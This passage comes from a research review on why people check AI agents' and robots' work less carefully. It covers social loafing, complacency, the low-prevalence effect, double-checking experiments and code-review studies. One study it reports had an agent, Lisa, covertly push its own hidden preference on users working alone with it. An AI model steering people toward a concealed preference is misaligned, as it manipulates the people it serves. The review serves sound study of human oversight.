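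Some of the inconsistency may come from differences between people. *Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of an AI teammate on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and on people's confidence in their own knowledge. *Examining the Antecedents of Creative Collaboration with an AI Teammate* (Siemon, Elshan and colleagues, 2022) found in an idea-generation experiment that a teammate's social presence affected motivation only indirectly, through people's willingness to depend on it and their commitment to the team. If these findings carry over to review, two engineers with the same agent could respond to it quite differently.

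In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) gave seven groups of four people a chatbot to help with a brainstorming and evaluation task on Discord, a messaging platform. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing. But every group had the chatbot, so the study can't show how hard participants would have worked without it. Seven groups would also be too few to detect a loss of the size that Diehl and Stroebe attributed to free riding.

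*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* varied how prominent the machine was. In the study, 18 pairs of people who knew each other held three video discussions with a talking agent named Lisa. In one, Lisa was at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed at the edge until someone invited it in. In the third, each person had to go to a private room to talk to it.

Participants with strong opinions on the topic reported the least loafing when Lisa was at the table, and those with flexible opinions reported no significant difference between arrangements. Neither result fits the idea that people loaf more when a machine seems more like a colleague, which predicts the most loafing with Lisa at the table. The result for participants with strong opinions is also shaky, because the printed test statistic (a chi-square of 5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to a *p*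 value of about 0.056, not the reported 0.046, and the text and a figure caption disagree about which arrangements differed.

In the same study, participants with strong opinions said they checked what Lisa told them for errors less when she was in a private room than when she waited at the edge of the shared one. The private room is the arrangement most like an engineer alone with her agent. According to the researchers, people went in with a specific question and accepted the answer if it seemed relevant and agreed with their views, which let Lisa push her own hidden preference unnoticed. In the shared discussions, the two humans often questioned her claims together. Having another person present seems to have helped, though the only measure of how carefully participants checked is their own reports.

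### What is missing with a machine partner

Resentment is an obvious difference between working with people and working with a model. The sucker effect depends on feeling exploited, and an agent that leaves a function half finished hasn't gained free time at the engineer's expense. *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task* (2025) reports that people judge someone who stands idle largely by how much difference that person could have made, given the workload, group size and any bottlenecks. If the engineer judged her agent that way while it sat idle during her review, she could ask it to run more tests, which would take her a few seconds.

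Two people working together can gradually lower their standards, each doing a little less because the other does. A coding agent doesn't write worse code in response to a careless review, so the person reviewing its work lacks some of the reasons people have for slacking in groups.

A person reviewing AI output also lacks some of the reasons that members of a human group have for working hard. Group members may not want to let the others down, and they know that a teammate could complain about them. People do extend some of this courtesy to machines. Participants often let Lisa, a machine agent, speak because ignoring her felt rude, and they were politer to her when their human partner was watching. But courtesy toward an agent is more likely to make a reviewer accept its work than inspect it. No experiment has measured the combined effect of these differences, so it isn't clear whether people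 should loaf more or less with a machine partner than with a human one.

### Algorithmic loafing

Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues nevertheless think the idea of loafing carries over to machines. They propose that a run of correct recommendations leads people to follow a machine mindlessly, and they tested this with 239 people in eight conditions, using decisions from criminal justice. They also varied how much participants learned about the machine's reasons and whether an outside person had validated its decisions.

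This extra information mostly did not change the accuracy of people's decisions. But when the machine was wrong, people who saw only explanations were better at overriding it, while people in whom the researchers had induced algorithmic loafing performed poorly. A reviewer's average accuracy can therefore look fine even if she misses the errors she is there to catch.

One objection to calling it loafing when people check less after a run of correct answers is that this can happen without pooled work. Someone checking a thermometer would also check it less after a run of correct readings. A person who has seen 50 correct recommendations has good reason to think the next one is probably correct. If she then checks too little, she has underestimated the error rate, and changing how much she feels like part of a team would not address the cause.

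Kathleen Richardson, a professor of ethics at De Montfort University, goes further. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes her on an experiment in which people missed more defects when they inspected circuit boards after a robot had. She rejects the idea that the person and the robot were collaborating at all. In her view, workers have always let tools do what they think the tools can do.

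Her objection is strongest where the machine's output is like a reading from an instrument. It is weaker for a coding agent that runs its own tests and reports that everything passed, because the agent has done part of the checking. Reviewers who check less carefully for that reason are treating their own search as redundant, much like the people who thought others were watching the same quadrant of a screen. Whether they think of the agent as a colleague or a tool makes little difference to that belief. *Algorithmic loafing* would be a reasonable name for this drop in effort if scrutiny fell further when reviewers thought the machine had already checked the work than when they had only seen it be right many times.

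People may check less carefully even when they feel responsible. In the circuit-board experiment described in *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off* (Reynolds, 2023), people felt responsible for the boards' quality whether or not a robot had checked them first, but they found fewer defects when it had.

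## Experiments on checking after another inspector

In some hospitals, one nurse calculates a patient's dose and a second nurse then recalculates it. Breast-screening programmes have two specialists read the same mammogram. These are sequential checks, in which one inspector examines something after another has finished. The check is blinded if the second inspector can't see the first one's result, and nonblinded otherwise.

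An engineer reviewing an agent's code does a nonblinded sequential check, if we count the agent's own tests as the first inspection. Her situation is much closer to the second nurse's than to brainstorming, because both look for errors in finished work and neither has to wait for a turn to speak. Sequential checks also let researchers compare people who think someone has already looked for the defects with people who don't, which is the comparison needed for the analogy with loafing. But unlike the first nurse, who didn't cause the patient's illness, the agent tests code it wrote itself, so if it misunderstood the task, the code and the tests may be wrong in the same way.

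### How much a second check should add

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has run many of the experiments on double-checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) explains why a second check is so attractive in theory. An inspector who finds 70% of defects misses 30%. A second inspector who is equally good and completely independent would miss 30% of those, or 9% of the total, so together they would find 91%. A third such inspector would raise the figure to 97.3%.

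Inspectors' results are rarely independent, even if the inspectors never meet, because some defects are hard for everybody to spot. Suppose 40% of defects are obvious and an inspector has a 50% chance of spotting each of the others. She finds 70% of all defects, but a second inspector like her finds only half of the remaining 30%, so together they find 85%. If the 30% she missed were invisible to everyone, a second inspector would add nothing, however hard she tried.

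Inspectors who know about each other may check less carefully. If only the second one does, and her detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, the pair still finds 82% of defects. If both rates fall to 45%, the pair finds about 70%, no more than one careful inspector would find alone.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, cites a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three then do better than one person, but larger crews do worse. We get the same pattern if one person finds 70% of defects and each added person lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points. Two people together then find 80% of defects, three find 78% and four find 68%. If loafing were that severe, a company that kept adding approvers would eventually let more defects through.

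The psychologists Corbett and Munneke ran two experiments, one on airport screening and one on mammograms, in which people didn't know they had a partner and so couldn't ease off because of one. In the airport experiment, 16 people with no security training saw each image for half a second and said whether they would call it back. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, detection improved greatly when the researchers combined the judgments of two participants. These pairs are the inspection equivalent of a nominal group, and their advantage comes entirely from combining what different people notice.

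### Two people monitoring one machine

The clearest evidence that people loaf when checking comes from partners who monitor a machine at the same time. Cymek and colleagues had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant control room for about 48 minutes. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, worked valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed 144 reaction chambers one by one. To check a diagnosis, they had to click two readings before the next chamber appeared. Some participants did all of this alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers and that only the pair's joint result would count.

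Solo participants checked an average of 112 diagnoses and those with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Over time, solo participants checked slightly more, while participants with a partner checked slightly less. The automated system never made a mistake for either group, so a long run of correct results can't explain this difference by itself.

Participants with a partner knew they weren't solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported feeling about as motivated and as accountable for it as solo participants did. A manager who asked reviewers how accountable they felt could easily miss a drop in effort of this size.

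The pairs covered 125 chambers, counting a chamber as checked if either partner checked it. This was not significantly more than the 112 that one person covered alone. Two independent people who each checked as often as a solo participant would have covered about 137. On these figures, loafing removed about half of the coverage that a second person should have added.

The loss is smaller when people expect feedback on their individual results. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, partners who expected no individual feedback loafed so much that their combined performance was no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs outperformed individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss.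 This is good evidence that the visibility of individual work matters in checking, as it does in shouting, because partners who expected feedback had just as much reason to think their work was redundant.

### Seeing what the first inspector found

Neither partner in the control room could see what the other had checked. In a nonblinded sequential check, the second inspector can see the first inspector's results and learn how good they usually are.

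Cymek describes several earlier experiments in which the first inspector's reliability seems to have mattered. In 1997, Conte and Jacobs had people check a document for errors. People who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. Bertović later had people search ultrasound images of a copper component for flaws. Telling some of them that a very experienced colleague had already inspected the images made no difference to how many flaws they found. The colleague's results contained only 66% of the flaws, so participants could see that many had been missed.

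In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested blinded and nonblinded checks in two experiments. Participants inspected chemical products while doing two other tasks. When the check was blinded, neither the first nor the second inspectors put in less effort than people working alone. When second inspectors could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and found fewer defects. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

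The second inspectors did not put the effort they saved into the parallel task that was theirs alone. This counts against one innocent explanation, that they had found a better use for their time. But it doesn't show that they felt less responsible. A partner who is nearly always right leaves few defects to find, and under the checking-time formula an inspector should then check less, however much they care.

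The blinded result fits poorly with the loafing account. Those inspectors knew that someone else was doing the same job, which should have made them loaf, as it did the partners in the control room. One possible reason for the difference, which no experiment has tested, is that the partners in the control room were monitoring an automated system that was already reliable, so each had two reasons to think a check was unnecessary.

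Cymek's 2024 experiments gave participants a single task that was more like mammography. They searched 320 noisy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E. The images stayed blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took. A colored frame signaled when they were taking too long.

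The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the nonblinded one had 57. Cymek randomly assigned them to work alone, be the first inspector or be the second inspector. In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a script that marked every target in the first three blocks of 80 images and none of the nine targets in the last block.

| | Blinded: targets found | Nonblinded: targets found in last block | Nonblinded: seconds per image | Nonblinded: false alarms per person or pair |
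|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo inspectors | 39.8% | 35.7% | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspectors | 49.7% | 44.4% | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspectors | 45.6% | 33.9% | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pairs | 70.9% | 67.3% | 16.04 | 4.28 |

The blinded experiment showed no social loafing. Two independent solo inspectors would be expected to find 63.7% of the targets between them (Cymek prints 64.93%, but her own figures give 63.7%), and the pairs found slightly more. Individually, members of pairs found somewhat more targets than solo inspectors did, though the difference wasn't significant. Two independent people with their detection rates would have found about 73%, more than the pairs did, so the pairs' advantage didn't come from covering each other's misses unusually well.

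In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. But they were only 8% faster than people working alone, which is the right comparison for judging whether they loafed. Most of the gap arose because first inspectors were slower than solo inspectors, though that difference fell just short of significance. First inspectors may have slowed down because they knew a partner would see their marks. A human pair may benefit from this extra care at the first stage, but an engineer has no reason to think that her agent tests its code more carefully because she will see the results.

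Second inspectors also found about as many of the unmarked targets as solo inspectors. But with 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. The script may also have made a loss less likely, because the marks stopped in the last block and some people probably noticed. The other groups uncovered less and less of each image as the session went on, but second inspectors did not. Cymek thinks their partner's apparent lapse made them try harder.

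The figure of 67.3% for nonblinded pairs needs particular caution because no such pairs worked together. Cymek combined the targets found by first inspectors with those found by second inspectors, who had seen the script's marks rather than a real partner's. If the second inspectors had seen marks from a real partner who found fewer than half of the targets, they might have worked harder from the start.

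Second inspectors made significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups, and this difference is harder to dismiss. They may have searched less, but they may also have been reluctant to mark something that a reliable partner had passed over.

### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening provides evidence from experts doing their normal jobs. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed the records of 1,119,191 women in England. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her for more tests. In about a third of cases, the second reader did not know the first reader's decision.

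When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if he could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if he couldn't. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, the second recalled 2.3% of these women whether or not he could see that decision. These records therefore show no sign that knowing about an earlier all-clear makes experts less likely to object. The engineer also usually starts from an all-clear, since she opens a change after its tests have passed.

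This evidence is limited because clinics were not assigned to blinding at random. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they couldn't have known what the second reader would decide, so the clinics must have differed in other ways. The records also show only the readers' decisions, not how carefully they looked.

A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger effect. Blinded double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for nonblinded reading. It also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Unlike the English clinics, the Dutch programme had no further step to settle disagreements between readers.

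### Checking after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?*, by Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch, reports the circuit-board experiment, in which the first inspector was a machine. Forty-two students searched 320 images for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. As in the letter searches, each image was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse.

All the students watched an industrial robot arm called Panda hold a webcam over trays of circuit boards, as if it were photographing them. The experimenters told the solo group that they and the robot would inspect different boards. They told the other group that the robot would inspect the boards first and pass on its results for a double check. The robot actually inspected nothing, and its red marks came from a script. Since the solo group also worked near the robot, the experiment compares collective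 work with coactive work, as a test of loafing should.

Each of the four blocks had 80 images and 24 defects. In the first three blocks, the robot marked every defect correctly. In the fourth, it marked 19 and missed five. The solo group saw no marks, so the researchers compared the groups on those five defects.

Solo inspectors found an average of 4.23 of the five, while people following the robot found 3.30 and so missed more than twice as many (1.70 against 0.77). The people following the robot didn't appear to be trying less hard. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and sped up from roughly 19 seconds per image at the start to 11 by the end. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, their performance and how responsible they felt.

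### Looking without processing

The researchers suggest that people following the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Something similar had happened in two earlier studies. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed its error but did not notice the error, and afterwards could not say what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not realize that the mode was wrong for the situation.

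The checking-time formula, in which detection depends on time multiplied by search efficiency, *k*, can give a sense of the size of such a lapse. If both groups spent 11 seconds on an image, the detection rates of 85% and 66% imply that *k* was about 42% lower for people following the robot. They found about as many defects as a solo inspector would in a little over six seconds. This is only a rough illustration, because it treats all people and all defects as alike.

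If the researchers are right, even a record of which lines the engineer scrolled through wouldn't show how carefully she checked them. She might not realize that she had taken in very little, since the people who inspected after the robot thought they had done a very good job.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that people looked without processing. The researchers left the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything, out of their statistical tests of time and area, although the averages for that block look similar. Uncovering part of an image with a mouse also doesn't prove that a person looked at it.

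The two groups spent equal time inspecting but may have used it differently. Those following the robot had its marks to verify, which left less time to search the rest of the board. They could have attended closely to everything they looked at and still have given the unmarked areas less time than solo inspectors did. Eye tracking could distinguish this from inattention. The researchers suggest measuring mental engagement from electrical activity in the brain.

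### How far to trust the robot result

The size of the effect is very uncertain because the experiment had 42 people and only five defects. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.1 to 1.8 defects. Working after the robot might therefore make almost no difference, or it might cause people to miss an extra third of the defects.

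The reported significance level is also generous. The paper gives *p* = .029 for *Z* = −1.83, but that *Z* corresponds to a *p* of about .034 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and about .067 in the more usual two-sided test. The printed effect size implies a slightly larger *Z* of 1.89, which gives the reported .029 in a one-sided test but still about .06 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that people following the robot would do worse, but the result is still borderline.

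The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, which is a more basic weakness. They advertised a "human-robot collaboration study" and a "visual inspection study" separately, and students chose which to join. People who volunteer for an inspection study may be better at inspecting. The researchers could not check for this, because the robot marked every defect in the first three blocks, leaving no unmarked defects on which to compare the groups.

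Those blocks also gave the groups very different experience. By the time the robot made its first mistake, the solo inspectors had spent about an hour finding defects and had probably found nearly 60 each. The people following the robot had seen 72 marked defects and had no unmarked ones to find, so they had less practice at searching and good reason to expect that there was nothing left to find. People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, even when nobody has checked before them, so the result might have been the same without any loafing.

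A different control group would help. Its members would work alone on the same boards with the same marks, but the experimenter would tell them that the marks showed faults already known from customer complaints and that nobody had inspected the rest of the board. They would have as few unmarked defects to find as the robot's partners, and as little practice. If they found more of the last five defects than the robot's partners did, the belief that the robot had already searched would be the likely reason. If they found equally few, loafing would not be needed to explain the result.

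The laboratory setting could have made the effect smaller than it would be at work. Students in an experiment know they are being studied, and a partition separated them from the robot. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation and says the next step is to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Later tests

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the circuit-board experiment. The closest is Cymek's nonblinded letter search, which also paired people with a partner who was perfect for three blocks and then missed targets in the fourth. It assigned people at random, and those with a partner found almost as many targets as those working alone (33.9% against 35.7%). This makes the robot result somewhat less convincing, but the two experiments differ in more than the kind of partner. The robot kept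 marking most defects in the last block, so its partners had little warning that anything had changed, whereas the human partner's marks disappeared.

Neither experiment compared a human first inspector with a machine, but a much larger 2026 study did, using grading instead of visual inspection. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes how Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

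Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often whether or not they thought AI had given them, but they corrected overly harsh grades less often when they thought the grades came from AI. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Megalokonomou attributes this to people interpreting strictness in an AI as competence.

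This pattern is hard to explain as loafing. A teacher who made less effort because a machine had already graded the work should overlook generous mistakes as well as harsh ones. The pattern fits better with teachers having particular beliefs about what AI gets right. But the study had no group that graded the work without seeing an earlier grade, so it can't show whether seeing one, from a human or a machine, made teachers less careful.

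## Loafing, complacency and the rarity of errors

The people who inspected circuit boards after a robot may have loafed, leaving the work to the robot. But they had also long seen it work accurately and leave almost nothing to find, which could have weakened their checking even without loafing. An engineer who reviews an agent's code has the same reasons to check less, so we can't tell from her missed errors alone which reason caused them.

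### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "automation bias" to mean a tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. The engineer is complacent if she doesn't open a file because the last fifty changes were fine. She shows automation bias if she opens it but believes the agent's description over the code, as in the commission errors of the flight task.

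In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and bias and proposed one model, based on attention, to explain both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the machine for attention. Cymek cites similar evidence that people catch fewer of a machine's errors when they are doing several tasks. An engineer who has to check AI output while writing her own code is in this position.

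Complacency doesn't require pooled work, so it could affect participants who worked alone in the control-room experiment as much as those with a partner. That is why the lower rate of checking among participants with a partner suggests loafing.

Complacency should also grow with experience of a particular machine. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into inline comments. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Complacency could explain these changes, but reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Telling the two explanations apart would require a count of the defects that got through.

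### When there is little to find

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the proportion of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

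Experts also miss more when their targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Misses may be even more likely when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

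Researchers usually analyze the effect with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from harmless things) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting one). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that studies consistently find that the criterion shifts and sensitivity changes little. A leading account adds a quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there.

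A numerical example shows why the criterion would shift. Suppose the engineer's suspicion of a change is a number that averages 0 for sound code and 2.5 for defective code, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With *p* as the defect rate, and *A* and *M* again as her costs for a false alarm and an escaped defect, she does best if she objects whenever her suspicion exceeds

1.25 + ln[(1 − p)·A / (p·M)] / 2.5

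If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of all changes are defective, the reviewer's threshold is 1.25 and she misses 11% of defects. If only 5% are defective, the threshold rises to 2.43 and she misses 47%. She then makes a mistake on about 3% of all changes, compared with 11% if she had kept the old threshold. So someone who is trying hard to be accurate can still miss a large share of rare errors.

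But the costs are not usually equal. If an escaped defect costs her 600 and a false alarm 30, as in the earlier example, the threshold at a 5% defect rate returns to 1.23 and she misses only 10% of defects. If she feels just half of the loss from an escaped defect, she misses 16%. Loafing and rarity therefore both raise her threshold, just as both shorten her checking time in the earlier formula.

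People don't seem to weigh stakes and frequency exactly as this calculation recommends. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared their effects by offering different rewards for different targets. Unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect on performance. Raising the stakes for the engineer should therefore help, though perhaps not enough to offset how rarely she finds anything.

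Feedback complicates the comparison with code review. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they learned whether their answers were right. Repeated confirmation that nothing was there seems to teach them that targets never appear. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, leading them to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. The engineer isn't told after each approval whether she was right, but she does see most releases run without trouble. This may act as loose feedback, though nobody seems to know whether it is enough to make her more reluctant to report errors.

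Loafing doesn't easily explain any of this, because people in these experiments mostly search alone. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection.

### Tiredness, first answers and errors beyond the reviewer

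Detection also declines during a long watch. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals, and found that performance dropped within the first half hour. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that appear only briefly, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A code change also stays on the screen, so an engineer can't miss a bug by looking away at the wrong moment, though she can read a line without taking it in.

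That kind of lapse may be part of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, mind wandering and the rarity of errors partly overlap as explanations for missed errors, because a reviewer who rarely finds anything has little to keep her mind on the task.

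In *Lean back or lean in?*, participants with and without a partner uncovered slightly less of each board as the session went on, and having a partner had no detectable influence on the decline. Participants may have been tiring, or they may have learned where defects never occur.

Anchoring is a pull toward an answer that one has already seen. Mitchell and colleagues describe people agreeing with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring can happen even when people don't think the source of the answer is competent or shares responsibility with them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

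Finally, a reviewer may be unable to find the error. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 people reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. But complex code may also tempt people to fall back on the suggested revision, as the researchers had suspected, so inability may not fully explain the result. A cleaner test would tell the reviewer that the code contains a defect, give her plenty of time and pay her well for finding it. If she still couldn't find it, making her feel more responsible wouldn't help.

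### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to the reviewer's situation help tell these causes apart. An experimenter can attribute the same earlier check to someone or something else, make errors more common, make the reviewer bear the loss alone, or hide the earlier result but still tell her that the check took place. The predictions below follow from the definitions, and researchers have tested only some of them.

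| Explanation | Same check, different stated source | Errors more common | Reviewer alone bears the loss | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Finds more if told nobody has checked | Finds more if the other checker now looks unreliable | Finds more | Little change, since she still knows of the other check |
| Automation complacency | Finds more if told no machine was involved | Finds more once she notices | Finds somewhat more, if she can put other tasks aside | Finds more, unless she already trusts the machine |
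| Automation bias | Accepts fewer wrong answers if they don't come from a machine | Accepts fewer, after some delay | Accepts fewer if she must answer for accuracy | Effect disappears |
| Low-prevalence effect | No change | Finds a much larger share | Finds somewhat more | No change |
| Decline of attention | No change | Declines more slowly | Declines more slowly, for a while | No change |
| Anchoring | Little change | Little change | Little change | Effect disappears |
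| Inability | No change | No change in the share found | No change | No change, or worse if the answer was useful |

Making errors more common is the least informative of the four, because most of the explanations predict that it will improve checking. But workplaces make this comparison most often, when they notice that people read a new and unreliable tool's output closely and later stop.

Hiding the first answer is more useful. Second inspectors who couldn't see the first result kept up their effort, which fits complacency or anchoring better than loafing. But seeing an earlier all-clear made no difference to the English mammogram readers, so anchoring was absent where we would most expect it.

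### Three awkward cases

Many people proofread less carefully when a spell-checker shows no red underlines. Suppose a writer knows that the program catches "recieve" but not "form" typed for "from". If she stops looking for misspellings but still looks for wrong words, she is dividing the work sensibly. If she also stops looking for wrong words, because pages without underlines have usually been fine, she is complacent. She is loafing only if she reads less carefully than she would read an unchecked page with the same number of mistakes left in it. By this test a person could loaf with a spell-checker, even though nobody regards it as a teammate, because loafing depends on her belief that something else has already looked for mistakes.

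An expert who has reviewed code for seven hours may miss a bug she would have caught in the morning. Tiredness is enough to explain this if she misses just as many bugs in code that nobody else has checked, and recovers after a night's sleep. But tiredness also makes reading more unpleasant, so it could make her more willing to rely on the agent's tests. Cymek cites research in which people working with machines cut their effort on the shared task further when their workload was high. Her misses could then come from both tiredness and loafing, and it might be impossible to tell how much each contributed.

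The third case is a reviewer who reads 20 of every 100 changes closely, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. Suppose she has decided that the usual error rate of 1% isn't worth a full check, and she samples to notice if the agent gets worse, though from outside this looks like neglect. If her close readings catch every defect, she has an 18% chance of finding at least one in her 20 at the usual rate. If the rate jumps to 10%, the chance is 88%, and she can start reading everything again. She isn't loafing if she would sample a solitary colleague's equally good code at the same rate. She might be loafing if she picks the shortest changes, or samples less as soon as she hears that someone else has looked.

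### Changing only the stated author

Several recent experiments have shown people identical code and varied only who they thought had written it. In the experiment with 385 participants, the label "human" or "AI" had no statistically supported effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four snippets, with labels stating whether the author was junior or senior and had used AI. The AI label did not change how they rated the code or its author, or how many comments they left.

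Engineers did rate the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's, but they didn't leave more comments on it. So a label can change what reviewers think of code without a visible change in how they check it. Three of the four snippets contained planted bugs, but the published outcomes are ratings and comment counts, which don't show how many bugs people found. Some engineers may also have overlooked the AI label, since it was part of the commit message and Butler and colleagues didn't test whether each person had noticed it.

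In contrast, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking and found that people looked longer at code labeled as AI-written. The researchers gave 32 software practitioners four files of human-written code and labeled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. The label increased viewing time by as much as 60% (15 seconds) on a complex 25-line function. Participants' eyes jumped about as far between resting points with the label as without it, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness.

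People may have looked longer at labeled code without being suspicious of it, because the label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between prompt and code to see whether they matched. Khojah and colleagues planted faults but didn't measure how many of them people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

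In two older and smaller experiments, the label did make a difference. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, told half of 28 developers that the code they were to check and fix came from an AI. Khojah and colleagues report that those who knew searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. They also describe an experiment by Bertram and co-authors in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch. An account based on redundancy would predict this shift, because tests are another check that reviewers can lean on. The shift could equally be a sensible way to examine a machine's work.

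Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if AI wrote it, and 19.4% if a human did. But respondents answered both versions of each question on the same page, and they may have been thinking of quite different code. The experiments that hold the code constant find smaller differences or none.

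Reviewers may still loaf when they check AI code. If they loafed equally with human and AI authors, a comparison of the two would show no difference. Detecting loafing requires a group who believe that nobody else has checked the code, and none of these experiments had one. The experiments also provide little evidence about complacency, which takes time to develop, because most participants saw only a few pieces of code. They do count against the idea that the word "AI" by itself makes reviewers careless.

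### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would vary who had *checked* the code. Every participant would review the same short pieces of code, with the same known faults marked, and look for the unmarked faults. Depending on the group, the experimenter would attribute the marks to a colleague, an AI model or a simple filter that matches text patterns. A control group would hear that the marks came from users' complaints rather than from a checker, as suggested for the robot experiment.

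The labels must not change how many errors people expect, or the results would mix the effect of loafing with the effect of beliefs about reliability. All groups should therefore go through the same practice round and receive the same true information about how many unmarked faults remain. Half of each group would be told that the rate is one piece of code in 20, and the other half that it is one in five. Before they start, the experimenter should also ask participants how many faults they expect to find.

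The experiment should also vary responsibility without changing how much money each person has at stake. If "shared" responsibility meant splitting a fine in two, people would have less to lose, and a drop in effort would be weak evidence that they felt less responsible. Instead, every participant could pay the same fine for each missed fault, and those with shared responsibility would learn that a co-signer, who never sees the code, pays an equal fine. Because the co-signer takes some of the blame but can't catch anything, this part of the experiment would test diffusion of responsibility without any redundancy.

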